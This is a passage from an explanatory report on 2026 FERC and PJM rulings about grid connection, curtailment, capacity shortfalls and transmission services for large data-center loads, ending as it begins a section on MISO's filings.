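| Non-firm contract demand, 200 MW | Less than $20 million | None | Up to 200 MW, if the grid has room |

The $70 million saving from choosing 200 MW of firm service is only worthwhile if the data center can do without the other 700 MW or replace it with batteries and backup generators. Other customers also benefit if the utility can plan a smaller grid. If the data center's controls fail and it draws all 900 MW, the grid has to carry more power than the utility planned for.

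### Keeping the data center to its limit

All three services require control equipment because of that risk. FERC doubted that fines alone would be enough. If a customer has 200 MW of firm service, the equipment must keep its grid power at or below 200 MW even when the plant suddenly stops. An interim customer needs equipment that can reduce its grid power when PJM instructs it to.

The customer pays for the studies needed to design this equipment, and both PJM and the transmission owner must approve it. Any special protection scheme it includes, meaning an automatic system that switches equipment off when a specified fault occurs, must be fully redundant. PJM must also write metering and data requirements that let it see how much power each customer is drawing.

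PJM wanted to disqualify a customer after one failure, but FERC's June ruling allows a second chance, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). PJM may end the service after a customer ignores a second instruction to cut its demand. If the control equipment malfunctions once, PJM can suspend service for up to 120 days, and after a second malfunction it can end the service. The customer could then return only on ordinary network service, after the utility had built any necessary upgrades, which could take years.

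The transmission owners must also propose fines for customers who exceed their limit. The rate would be twice the price of firm contract demand, and an hour would count as a violation if the customer exceeded the limit in even one five-minute interval. Repeated violations within a day, week, month or year would cost more. The money would go to customers who followed the rules.

### Generators behind the meter

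Many factories and campuses have long had their own generators, which supply them without using the transmission system. PJM calls this behind-the-meter generation. Its tariff let a utility subtract the generator's output from the customer's demand before calculating the network charge, a practice known as netting, and set no limit on netting at a single location. FERC objected that PJM still had to supply these customers when their generators failed, but did not count their full demand when it planned the grid or the region's power supply.

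PJM proposed a 50 MW threshold for netting. It would have applied the threshold to the size of the generators, and a site above it would have lost netting altogether. In February 2026, PJM planned to ask for 200 MW instead if FERC refused to protect existing arrangements, according to its *Update Regarding BTMG Reforms and New Transmission Service Products* (2026). FERC accepted 50 MW in June but applied it to the load, so a larger site can still subtract the first 50 MW. Generators used only for backup do not count.

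Under the old rule, a utility could owe no network charge for a factory that uses 120 MW and has a 120 MW generator. In the same hypothetical zone, FERC's version applies the charge to 70 MW, or $7 million a year, while PJM's version would have applied it to all 120 MW, or $12 million. FERC acknowledged that the change would have economic consequences but gave more weight to reliability, adequate supply and the risk of shifting costs to others.

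A generator with a contract in place on December 18, 2025, can keep the old rule until the contract ends, including any renewals the contract already allowed, even if the generator isn't running yet. PJM suggested that contracts for fuel or maintenance might qualify, and FERC added that engineering and construction contracts might too. The exemption is broad, so the new limit's effect in its first years will depend on how PJM applies the exemption. Sites without a qualifying contract have until December 18, 2028, according to CES's *PJM Responds to FERC's December Order on Co-Located Load*.

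Utilities, industrial customers, environmental groups and developers asked FERC to reconsider or clarify parts of the December ruling, and FERC changed two things. It let customers with behind-the-meter generators buy any of the three new services if they can limit their demand. The December ruling had allowed them only network service. FERC also exempted some combined heat and power plants from the 50 MW limit, if the owner can show that the factory the plant supplies stops when the generator does, for example because the factory runs on the generator's steam. PJM had wanted to protect a wider class of existing plants with special federal status, but FERC saw no good reason to treat them differently from other generators. Opponents can still challenge the ruling in court.

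### What is in force

PJM wanted to start the three services on June 1, 2029, because it needed time to buy capacity for firm contract demand customers and to change the software that runs its markets and grid. In an April 2026 brief, PJM also told FERC that it could start accepting and studying requests as soon as FERC set the terms. FERC replied in June that the matter was urgent and told PJM to explain whether any of the services could begin sooner.

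PJM had to file all of its corrections by August 17. In its *Motion for Extension of Time for Specified Compliance Requirements* (2026), it asked to delay some of them until November so that it could file them with its proposal for large loads in general. Constellation agreed, provided that the August filing included complete terms for interim service. On August 10, PJM (2026) promised to include them and to propose an earlier start date for that service. FERC granted the extension on August 14.

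That left the two contract demand services for November. Meeting materials on PJM's *Co-Located Load Order Workshop* page show that PJM was still discussing draft tariff language for the new services with its members in late October. On November 16 it announced a larger proposal that would create new services for large loads, including some far from any power plant. It asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by mid-March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026).

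As of early December 2026, the procedures FERC accepted in April for new plants were in force. FERC had approved the 50 MW netting limit, but its June ruling set no start date. PJM had put December 31, 9998, in the tariff as a placeholder, and FERC asked for more information before choosing a real date. FERC still had to approve the detailed terms of firm and non-firm contract demand, and no customer was publicly known to have taken either of these services or interim service.

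## PJM's plan to curtail data centers that bring no new generation, and its rejection

PJM was short of generating capacity before any customer could sign up for the new transmission services. It buys capacity at auctions a year or more ahead, as commitments from power plants, batteries and flexible customers. It aims to buy enough that a shortage forces outages only about once in ten years.

In its December 2025 auction, PJM bought 134,479 MW for the year beginning June 2027, which left it 6,623 MW, or nearly 5%, below its target. The next auction closed on July 7, 2026, and left the following year 6,831 MW short. Prices reached the cap in both auctions, and in the second the cap was $325 per megawatt per day, or about $119,000 per megawatt for the year. PJM (2026) told FERC on August 13 that supply had grown by about 1,300 MW between the two auctions, but that demand had grown faster, mostly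 because of data centers.

In 2025, PJM forecast 32,000 MW of demand growth, nearly all from data centers. In January 2026, after improving its methods, it lowered its forecast of the 2030 peak by 875 MW, less than 3% of that growth. PJM still thought data center demand could grow by 70,000 MW by 2038, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

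### PJM's July report on generation

On July 20, FERC received the generation report it had ordered in June, PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026). PJM expected to file two proposals within weeks. One was a "backstop," a one-time purchase of new capacity outside the regular auctions. The other was rules for serving data centers while the region remained short of capacity. PJM, its market monitor and groups of its members had between them drafted 13 versions of the purchase and 11 of the rules.

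PJM's other plans were slower. It was considering three ways to redesign the capacity market:

- Require long-term contracts covering most of the region's demand.
- Let areas within PJM choose different levels of reliability, so that everyone would know in advance which areas a shortage would hit first.
- Pay power plants less for capacity and more for the energy and reserves they provide.

PJM expected to file a redesign in 2027. It hoped to file changes to its reserve markets by the end of 2026, if its members endorsed them.

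The report also listed four changes to generator connections that FERC had already accepted. One made it easier to use spare capacity at existing plants' connections, and another let replacement plants take over the grid rights of retiring ones. Under the third, PJM picked 51 projects in 2025 that it expected to supply more than 9,300 MW of reliable capacity. The fourth was a new fast track for large plants. PJM was also looking at whether some generators could start up before it finished all their studies.

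New plants take years to build, so most of this could do little for the shortage due to start in June 2027. The exception was the rules on whose power to cut.

### Refuse the connection, or connect and curtail

PJM's independent market monitor, which watches its markets for abuse and flawed rules, asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large new data centers only when the region has enough transmission and capacity to serve them reliably. It also asked FERC to make PJM write that rule into its tariff. FERC unanimously denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. The monitor had not shown that the tariff was unlawful or that PJM was violating it, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's reliability council. RTO Insider reported that some parties shared the monitor's worries but wanted FERC to deal with them in cases that were already open.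 FERC noted that it expected PJM to file its own proposals, including one to curtail large loads when the system was strained.

PJM's Board had announced that approach, called "connect and manage," in a letter on January 16. Data centers could connect without waiting for new power plants, but PJM could have their power cut when supply ran short. The Board also called for the backstop purchase and a review of the capacity market. The same day, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of 13 PJM states published principles supporting a backstop and protection for households from higher capacity prices.

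A PJM task force met five times on the curtailment rules between March and May. On May 19 the Board merged that work with the talks on the backstop, since there would be less reason to curtail a data center that received capacity from the backstop purchase. Members took advisory votes on all 11 versions of the rules on June 30, and none got two-thirds support. The Board chose a version in July, and PJM filed it under section 205 on August 13.

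### Whose power PJM could have cut

PJM renamed the plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service, though for a data center it was a condition of connecting without new capacity. It would have applied to sites of 50 MW or more that began service after June 1, 2027, and to later expansions at sites previously below that size. PJM would have treated affiliated facilities within a mile of each other as one site, so that a company could not avoid the plan by building several 40 MW data centers side by side. Unlike the definition FERC suggested in June, PJM's included co-located data centers and had no minimum voltage.

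The utility or supplier serving each large load would have reported it to a new PJM registry, with its opening date, expected peak, backup generators and any new capacity it had arranged. PJM would then have worked out how much of the load had no capacity behind it:

*uncovered load = registered peak − (new capacity ÷ capacity PJM requires per megawatt of peak demand)*

The division converts capacity into the demand it can support. If PJM required exactly 1 MW of capacity per megawatt of peak demand, a 300 MW data center that brought 200 MW of new capacity would have 100 MW of demand uncovered.

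Before each delivery year began in June, PJM would have limited cuts to the region's capacity shortage or the total uncovered load, whichever was smaller. It would have divided that amount among the utilities' areas in proportion to their uncovered load. For example, if the region were 6,000 MW short and new large loads had 10,000 MW uncovered, PJM could have cut up to 6,000 MW, and an area with 2,500 MW of the uncovered load would have had to provide up to 1,500 MW of the cuts. If only 4,000 MW were uncovered, PJM could have cut all of it and still been 2,000 MW short.

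The second case was more likely at first. PJM expected to be more than 6,000 MW short at the start of June 2027, but no data center already running on June 1 would have counted as new. The plan would have become more useful as new data centers opened, but it would also have let more of them open before there was capacity to serve them.

During the year, PJM would have used these cuts only when it expected too little supply to maintain its reserves or needed to prevent a failure from spreading across the grid. PJM's operators would have told each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have chosen which customers to cut under state-approved plans. Data centers could have shut down equipment or, as PJM (2026) explained in a July summary, switched to on-site backup power. The cuts would have come before PJM called on businesses it pays to reduce demand, according to Power Magazine's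 *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. Forced outages for ordinary customers would have remained the last resort.

PJM proposed a maximum rate for compensating data centers. It left each state and utility to decide whether to compensate a data center and which customers would pay.

The program had no end date, but it would have gone dormant after three consecutive years without a shortage, and the data centers it covered would have lost their "new" status. If a shortage then returned in June 2036, for example, PJM could have curtailed only large loads that opened after that date. The plan excluded areas where the utility secures its own capacity instead of relying on PJM's auctions.

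### Bringing new capacity

A data center could have reduced its uncovered load to zero by contracting for new capacity, an option PJM called "bring your own new capacity." It could have bought from several projects, and one power plant could have served several data centers, as long as nobody sold the same megawatt twice.

PJM wanted to prevent a data center from contracting with an existing plant and leaving other customers short of power. A new plant or battery would qualify, as would an expansion of an existing plant or the revival of one that had closed before April 10, 2026. New commitments from other customers to reduce their demand would also qualify. PJM saw those commitments as a temporary option for data centers that would be ready before their power plants. The data center could rely on them for the first few years, then replace them with the finished plant.

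The owner of the new capacity would have had to offer it in PJM's auctions at a price of zero for ten years, and could not have sold it outside PJM during that time. A zero offer practically guarantees that PJM takes the capacity, though the owner still receives the auction price. PJM would have added the data center's demand to the auction at the same time, so the extra supply and demand would have roughly canceled out and other customers' prices would have hardly changed. The capacity would have stayed matched to the data center permanently unless the data center closed for good.

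PJM also planned to stop buying capacity for new data centers that had not brought their own, starting with the auction for the year beginning June 2029. This would have kept their demand from raising the price everyone pays for capacity. PJM would also have found it hard to manage without the curtailment rules, because it would have been connecting customers for whom it had bought no capacity.

### PJM's case and the response

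PJM told FERC that new large loads were a separate class of customer because their rapid arrival was the main cause of the shortage. These customers would face cuts only in years when the region was short of capacity, and they could avoid the cuts by bringing capacity. PJM also cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026. By August, 38 data center companies had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promising to build, bring or buy the new generation they needed and to pay its full cost. PJM argued that its plan would affect companies that broke that promise or had never made it.

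On state powers, PJM argued that it would only tell utilities how many megawatts to cut. It compared the plan to a service FERC had approved for SPP, under which SPP can interrupt a large load until its supplier has secured enough generation or the necessary grid upgrades are finished.

PJM's members agreed far more on the registry than on the cuts. In a July poll, 82% of 66 respondents said that registering large loads was necessary to make data centers pay for the capacity they needed. They included utilities, large customers and six owners of power plants. Seven of the ten rival proposals from members also had a registry, including those from consumer advocates, a group of utilities and the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council. Data center representatives told PJM that they needed clear rules before they could complete contracts for new generation.

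State legislators wrote to the Board about its July decisions. PJM (2026) replied on August 10 that data centers could use a range of resources that states preferred, and that it had included a New Jersey measure on reducing peak demand in the backstop plan. These concessions concerned which resources would count and did not settle whether PJM could decide that one group of retail customers should lose power first.

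### FERC's October 9 order

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. It ruled that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026), from a gas-industry news site, reports that FERC accepted two small pieces and rejected the rest mainly because of state powers. PJM had told FERC that the commission could approve some parts separately, including the registry.

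The proposed tariff weakened PJM's argument about state powers. PJM promised to let utilities and states choose which customers to curtail, but the tariff required utilities to make the cuts "among the Eligible New Large Loads" in their areas. A state would have had little room to protect a new factory or to spread the cuts among old and new data centers. The plan also required suppliers to bring new capacity for their new large loads, which comes close to intruding on the states' authority over generation.

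The discrimination problem comes from the plan's cutoff date, because a data center's opening date is a poor measure of how much it contributes to a shortage. If two identical data centers opened in May and July 2027, both would add to the shortage, but only the second would have faced the new cuts. PJM had a practical reason for the cutoff, since companies whose data centers were already open could not go back and plan for the rule.

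The order left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). States can still decide which retail customers lose power first, and PJM can already receive utilities' plans for those cuts. But shortages are regional, so if Virginia cut power to its data centers first and Ohio did not, Virginia's cuts would help prevent outages in Ohio too. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others.

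PJM had scheduled December 9, 2026, as the start of its auction for the year beginning June 2029. It had told FERC that leaving new data centers out of the auction depended on the rules for bringing new capacity. Without those rules, the auction would presumably have to include the data centers' demand. A price cap that FERC extended in April limits how much this can cost other customers but does not add supply.

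Some companies may bring capacity even without PJM's curtailment plan. Three days before the order, Google and Constellation announced a deal for 890 MW of new nuclear supply. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) contrasted the deal with PJM's attempt to impose cuts. Even if all of the new supply arrived in time, it would cover only about 13% of the shortage in the July auction.

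PJM has since proposed services for large loads willing to limit their demand, as part of its November plan to study load and generation together. Letting data centers choose a limited service raises fewer legal problems than forcing them to accept cuts, but PJM can't count on enough data centers volunteering.

### The backstop purchase

PJM had filed the backstop plan on July 31. PJM wanted to buy about 6,800 MW of new capacity, roughly the shortage in the July auction, under 15-year commitments starting in June 2028. The Board had rejected a voluntary version because it would not give enough assurance that anyone would buy the capacity, according to the Board's July decision letter (PJM, 2026). Utilities that met certain conditions could still opt out. Batteries would have had an advantage because developers can build them quickly, according to Energy-Storage.news.

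The hard part was deciding who would pay. PJM planned to divide the cost among utilities' areas according to how much their forecasts of added load grew between the delivery years beginning in 2026 and 2028. Each state would then have to make sure that data centers paid, rather than households in the same area. If the data centers never arrived, the area would still owe its share for 15 years.

FERC approved only part of the plan in late September because of concerns about how PJM would allocate the cost. PJM then postponed the auction, for which it had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. Chairman Swett called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). On October 8, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*,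 2026). It also told FERC that PJM should track whether each project opens, shrinks or is canceled, so that the costs of new generation go to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

By early November, PJM had revised the plan and might buy as little as 630 MW. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies attributed the drop of more than 90% to lower large-load forecasts from utilities, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The lower forecasts may well be more realistic if they leave out duplicate requests. But the original plan would have charged utilities according to their forecast growth, which also gave them a reason to forecast less. If they have cut their forecasts too much, PJM will buy too little and the shortage will return when the data centers open.

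### A fast track for large power plants

The expedited track for generators is already in force. PJM proposed it on February 27, 2026, and FERC accepted it on June 9, with the rules taking effect on June 10 and July 31. PJM can consider up to ten requests a year for two years, from new plants or expansions of at least 250 MW that can start operating within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Developers must commit to a firm start date and get a commitment to a faster review from the state authority that approves the site or, in some cases, from a state executive.

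FERC found that the track would help with the near-term shortage by bringing a limited number of large projects onto the system quickly. If developers filled all 20 places, the projects would add at least 5,000 MW, based on the minimum project size. PJM would count less than their full size toward capacity because every plant sometimes breaks down. A project that enters in late 2026 and takes the full three years would start in late 2029, more than two years after the shortage is due to begin.

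## PJM's November 2026 proposal to study load and generation together

On November 16, 2026, PJM asked FERC to let it study power plants, large loads and requests for long-term transmission service in a single review lasting about a year. This plan, which it calls Fast Energization, is PJM's main response to the June order. The filing is 1,067 pages long, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Isabel Miller's *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (2026). FERC had not ruled by early December, so PJM's older processes remain in force.

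### What PJM does now

PJM has no queue for data centers. The local utility studies the physical connection, and PJM learns about most new data centers through its yearly demand forecast. Utilities send in "large load adjustments," their estimates of future demand from data centers and other big customers. Twelve utilities presented adjustments for the 2027 forecast in September, and PJM (2026) began checking them under new guidelines on how likely each project is to go ahead. The adjustments can change a lot in a year. In comments that FERC cited in June, the utility company Exelon reported that the latest adjustment for its Chicago subsidiary, ComEd, showed 11,000 MW of growth by 2040, 6,000 MW more than the previous year's.

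Only a supplier that needs new long-term firm service has to join the queue for power plants, which works in cycles. FERC approved the current design in November 2022, but PJM had older requests to clear and didn't write to FERC about starting application reviews for the first full cycle until February 2026 (PJM, 2026). PJM studies all the projects in a cycle as a group, in three phases. In the first, which takes up to 120 days, engineers look for overloaded lines and roughly estimate the cost of fixing them. The second and third phases take up to 180 days each and add more detailed tests and designs.

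After each phase, developers have 30 days to decide whether to stay. PJM then has to recalculate, because each withdrawal changes the flow of power and can mean different upgrades or a bigger share of the cost for the remaining projects. The phases and decision periods add up to 570 days. Checking applications and completing contracts brings the total to about two years.

On August 3, PJM announced that 715 projects totaling 201,500 MW had qualified for the first cycle, according to Power Magazine. T&D World's *PJM Fast Tracks 700 Energy Projects into First Reformed Grid Review* reported that PJM expected to review them in one to two years and had no backlog left from the old queue. PJM therefore proposed to replace its new generator process before it had completed one full cycle.

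### Three months of quick rounds

Donnie Bielak, PJM's director of interconnection planning, gave members a first outline of the proposal on July 30. In *Show Cause for Large Loads Conceptual Approach*, Bielak (2026) proposed reducing the three phases to one and optimizing the set of grid upgrades no more than twice. He also raised the possibility of capping the number of applications and noted that the shorter timeline would depend on progress in automation.

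The timetable was more detailed by August 18, when *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026) split the year into three months of "winnowing," eight months of full study and one month to finish agreements. PJM still described this as subject to change. Before a cycle opened, software would check each generator developer's technical data and its right to use its site, and developers could fix any problems before the cycle began.

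Winnowing would consist of three to five turns, each two to three weeks long. In each turn, PJM would run simplified reliability tests, and software would estimate the cost and construction time of the necessary upgrades. To continue, a developer would post security for a growing share of that cost, and could lose the money by leaving later. By the last turn, the security would cover the full estimated cost, and PJM would issue a provisional agreement.

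In the eight-month study, PJM and the transmission owners would run the tests that software cannot simplify. These include stability tests, which check that generators stay synchronized after a fault, and short-circuit tests, which check that breakers can interrupt the fault current. The owners would design the upgrades, and PJM would check that the upgrades work and are the right size. Lawyers would negotiate the contract during the study.

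The biggest change for developers is when they have to commit money. Under the current rules, a generator developer deposits $4,000 per megawatt when it applies. The required amount rises to 10% of the developer's estimated upgrade costs after the first phase and 20% after the second, and the developer posts security for the full cost only after the third. The table compares the current and proposed rules for a 300 MW plant whose share of the upgrade costs is $40 million in every estimate.

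| Time since the study began | Security posted, current cycle | Security posted, August outline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.2 million | $40 million |
| 5 months | $4 million | $40 million |
| 12 months | $8 million | $40 million, with a final agreement |
| 19 months | $40 million | Study already finished |

The rule should drive out speculative projects early, which would reduce the recalculations needed when developers leave late. But a developer would have to risk the full amount on a quick estimate, before anyone had run the stability and short-circuit tests. If the full study raised the cost from $40 million to $60 million, the developer would have to find another $20 million or risk its security. A large data center company could absorb that more easily than a small solar developer, so the rule may partly favor wealthier developers, although it is meant to select projects that are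 ready.

The November filing kept the basic idea. PJM Inside Lines described an initial screening with quick rounds of analysis, followed by readiness requirements that are stricter and apply earlier than today's.

### What a joint study could save

PJM argues that a joint study would remove duplicate work. The study could also show that a power plant and a data center need less new transmission together than separately, a point the Energy Department made in its 2025 proposal.

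Suppose a single line that can carry 500 MW connects a town to the rest of the grid. The town uses 300 MW at its peak and 100 MW at its lowest. One developer wants to build a 400 MW data center there, and another wants to build a 700 MW power plant.

| Case | Flow on the line at the town's peak | Flow in the quietest hour |
|---|---|---|
| Data center only | 700 MW in | 500 MW in |
| Power plant only | 400 MW out | 600 MW out |
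| Both | None | 200 MW out |
| Both, but the plant has failed | 700 MW in | 500 MW in |

If engineers study the projects separately, each appears to need a bigger line. Together they fit on the existing line as long as both are running. But planners also have to prepare for the plant to fail, which would leave the line 200 MW too small at the town's peak demand.

The data center could avoid the upgrade by taking firm service for 200 MW and agreeing to cut the rest when necessary. It would face cuts only when the plant next door was down, whereas without the plant it would face them whenever the town used more than 100 MW, which is almost always. A developer can see that difference in a joint study, which makes the flexible services more useful.

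The weakness of this approach is that the two projects depend on each other. If the plant's developer quits after the study, the data center either needs the bigger line or has to accept constant cuts to its power. Requiring full financial security makes quitting expensive but can't prevent it. A plant may also open years after the data center it is supposed to balance.

PJM had told FERC in July that it would improve its studies of plants near large loads, as FERC noted when it granted the pause. PJM had also promised to consider alternatives to new lines. Bielak's August outline had no separate step for comparing these alternatives with conventional upgrades, and it left the transmission owners to propose the fixes. FERC wanted engineers to justify a conventional upgrade in every study report, and eight months is long enough to do that if the tariff requires it.

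The joint study would not determine whether the region has enough power. Bielak told members that PJM was handling that question separately, but Howland reported that FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan in October.

### A year instead of 60 to 90 days

FERC had suggested that the entire study of a large load take no more than 60 to 90 days. PJM has publicly defended taking a full year mainly by saying that the process now takes two years. That comparison is fair for power plants and for suppliers requesting new long-term service. It is much less convincing for a data center whose supplier already buys network service, because that supplier doesn't have to wait in the two-year queue today. For that data center, the year-long study could be an additional step.

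PJM's one-year timeline also covers only part of the work. Bielak told members that the changes would not alter the transmission owners' process for connecting large loads, so a developer would still need the utility's studies of the physical connection in addition to PJM's work on the transmission service. The developer might lose little time if the two ran in parallel, but the total could get longer if the utility waited for PJM's results before completing its design.

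The screening stage comes closest to what FERC asked for. Under the August outline, an applicant would have an estimate of the upgrades, their cost and their construction time after three months. FERC had asked only for non-binding estimates, but it also wanted detailed simulations, and PJM's estimates at this stage would come from simplified tests. PJM could argue that it delivers a first answer in about 90 days, though that answer would be hard to call a finished study.

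FERC also wanted suppliers to be able to apply at any time, but PJM's outline keeps the cycles. If PJM opened one cycle a year, a supplier that just missed it would wait almost 12 months for the next one and get its agreement nearly two years after it was ready to apply. PJM has some reason for keeping the cycles, since engineers can study projects jointly only if the requests arrive together. The savings in the example above depend on that joint study, but a data center with no suitable plant nearby would have to wait for the cycle without getting those savings.

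FERC can still approve the plan under section 205 even if it would have preferred a faster one, and the 60-to-90-day range was only a preliminary view. FERC could also accept the joint study for generators and keep the June case open to press PJM for a shorter process for loads. That seems sensible, because the case for combining the studies is strongest where a plant and a data center are close together, and many requests won't come in such pairs.

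### Service before the upgrades are finished

PJM's rules prevent network service from starting until the utility has installed all the equipment needed for reliable operation, no matter how quickly PJM finishes a study.

In July, Bielak sketched a way to start earlier. PJM already runs "interim deliverability" studies to calculate how much a project can use the grid before its upgrades are complete. PJM would use them to find how much firm service the existing lines can support. The rest would be non-firm, and PJM could cut it under set operating procedures. If the lines could support 120 MW of a 300 MW data center, the supplier would get 120 MW of firm service at first and up to 180 MW more whenever the grid had room. Bielak compared the non-firm part to "energy only" power plants, which can sell electricity when there is room on the wires but do not count as dependable capacity.

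The November filing includes an interim service and services for data centers that have their own power plants or can reduce their demand. PJM is building on the services that FERC required for co-located loads, and those services cost more than the basic transmission charge. In a July summary of FERC's rulings, PJM (2026) told members that customers would also pay some administrative charges and certain redispatch costs, which arise when a crowded line forces PJM to run more expensive plants.

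For a developer facing four years of construction, starting with 120 MW is probably worth more than saving a year on the study. The value depends on how often PJM would cut the other 180 MW.

### Staying connected during a disturbance

PJM filed its ride-through rules separately on the same day, and they have a more urgent history. On July 22, 2026, after a routine disturbance on the grid, data centers using nearly 3,900 MW switched to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history. It was more than twice the size of the 2024 event in northern Virginia and affected voltage, frequency and power plants across the Eastern Interconnection, which covers roughly the eastern half of the country.

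The filing would create a category called large computational load for computing facilities of 50 MW or more. The threshold matches FERC's suggested definition of a large load, but the category would exclude a steel mill of the same size. The exclusion makes sense for this rule because the problem comes from how data centers protect their computers.

Before connecting and operating, new facilities would have to show that they can stay connected through specified changes in voltage and frequency. Existing facilities would have a year to do so, counted from the rule's start date or their own opening, whichever is later. PJM asked for a start date of January 16, 2027, so data centers already running would have until January 2028.

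PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of these loads, and the July transfer equaled nearly 40% of that. A rule covering only new data centers would have left most of the current risk in place. The rule is harder to enforce at existing sites because their owners chose equipment and signed contracts under different terms. FERC had also asked about limits on how fast demand may rise or fall, which PJM left for later work with its members.

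### What the transmission owners have to add

PJM's filing cannot cover the whole June order, because the transmission owners have to file the cost recovery agreements, the rates for the new services and the fines. In July a group that included American Electric Power, Dominion, Exelon and FirstEnergy told FERC it expected to do so by November 16. The group had not decided whether FERC's transparency demands also required changes to how owners plan their local networks.

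Silver Run, the smaller transmission company, listed similar subjects. It also expected changes covering how to define a large load and how to evaluate alternative technologies, and it promised to coordinate with PJM.

The security in PJM's study mainly protects others if a project quits before or during construction. It does not replace the owners' cost recovery agreements, because only those would protect others if a data center opens but uses much less power than it requested.

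PJM proposes to address costs by showing states which transmission upgrades data centers have caused, so that the states can bill those data centers. This would fix a problem, since PJM now handles service for large loads through several processes and states cannot easily see the total. But neighboring cooperatives would still depend on the owners' agreements for protection.

The flexible services are also hard to judge without prices, because a developer choosing between firm and non-firm service needs to know the discount. As of early December, FERC had not approved final rates for these services or a standard cost recovery agreement for PJM.

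### The members' vote and the objections

PJM planned to hold a vote in its Members Committee on October 28, which would not bind its Board. PJM did not mention a result when it announced the filing in November. It asked FERC for a 60-day comment period instead of the usual 21 days, partly so that it could keep talking with members and possibly improve the proposal.

In October, before the filing, the data center companies' trade group, the Data Center Coalition, warned PJM's Board that a combined process might complicate connections and lengthen delays for both data centers and power plants, according to a Reuters report that Isabel Miller quoted.

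Large corporate buyers of electricity made a similar complaint afterward. John Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, called the Fast Energization plan a "mega queue" that would slow new generation and customer connections. Miller directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which had supported PJM's request for more time in August. These companies want power quickly, so their opposition deserves some weight, although they also have an interest in avoiding stricter deposits.

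PJM itself had made much the same argument a year earlier, in response to the Energy Department's proposal for a national process. PJM (2025) warned that centralized load studies would bring costs, complications and delays, many of them outside a grid operator's control. It thought these would likely undermine the goal of speed, especially given the possible effects on the process for connecting generators. PJM also insisted that any such process include the utilities and transmission owners, because they own the equipment and know it best.

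The new plan meets that last condition, since the owners would help run the tests and would design the upgrades. For the rest, PJM argues that earlier deposits will shrink the pool of projects and that quick screening rounds will let developers find out sooner whether to continue. Both are plausible, but the first cycle of the current process has 715 projects even after PJM introduced deposits and readiness rules, and the new process would add large loads to the same study. If too many projects survive the screening, the eight-month study will be the bottleneck, and a delay caused by one group of power plants could hold up unrelated data centers.

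### When it would start

PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by March 16, 2027. The ruling could come later, as it did for PJM's separate fast track for large power plants. PJM wanted an answer on that plan by May 28, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026). But PJM amended the filing on April 10, and FERC approved it on June 9, 60 days after the amendment, according to the dates in FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026). An amendment can restart FERC's deadline, so any improvements that PJM negotiates this winter may delay the ruling.

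Even with prompt approval, the new process would not start until late 2027, and the first batch of projects would not finish it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). A 12-month study that began in late 2027 would end in late 2028, so the 2029 date suggests that the 12 months exclude some of the steps an applicant has to complete, possibly the checks before each cycle.

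The long lead time gives existing projects some of the protection FERC asked for. The 715 projects in the first generator cycle could receive their results between summer 2027 and summer 2028, so some may still be under study when the new process opens.

The plan starts too late to do much about the data center growth PJM expects this decade. A data center that gets its agreement in 2029 and then needs several years of grid construction would open after 2030, unless it accepts interim service. Until the new process starts, suppliers will keep adding data centers through the utilities' studies and the yearly forecast. PJM had accepted four generation projects into its separate fast track by mid-November.

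## MISO: separate filings on reliability, non-firm service and new generation

MISO runs the grid in 15 central states, from Minnesota to Louisiana, and in Manitoba, Canada. A working group of its members was already drafting rules for large loads when FERC issued the June order, so MISO responded in several filings. In August it told Missouri's regulators that the group's plans largely matched the order. MISO and its transmission owners had asked for the pause to work on what those plans left out, according to MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026).

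| Filing | Date in 2026 | Subject | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation report | July 20 | Whether the region has enough power plants | Complete, changed no rule |
| Zero-injection agreement | August 18 | Plants that serve a load at the same substation | Proposed |
| Reliability requirements | August 28 | How large loads must behave on the grid | Proposed |
| Joint study | October 2 | Large loads and the new plants that will supply them | Proposed |
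| November response | November 16 | FERC's remaining demands | Proposed |

By early December there was no public sign of a FERC ruling on any of the four proposals, although the normal 60 days had passed for the first three. A delay like this usually means the operator asked for a later start date, as MISO did for the reliability requirements, or FERC asked for more information.

### Why utilities and states have a larger part than in PJM

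Utilities and other suppliers in MISO are mainly responsible for securing enough generating capacity, and state regulators oversee them, according to testimony in a filing by the consumer group Public Citizen. Most of these utilities are vertically integrated, meaning one company owns power plants and lines and sells electricity to customers. When a data center applies for a connection, such a utility can plan it, build a plant and propose the retail price. State regulators then review the plant and the price, and MISO checks the effect on the regional grid.

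PJM's suppliers rely much more on capacity auctions than MISO's do. A shortfall in PJM's auctions led to the curtailment plan that FERC largely rejected in October. MISO has made no similar proposal. It can leave supply to the utilities and their regulators, at least while the region has enough capacity.

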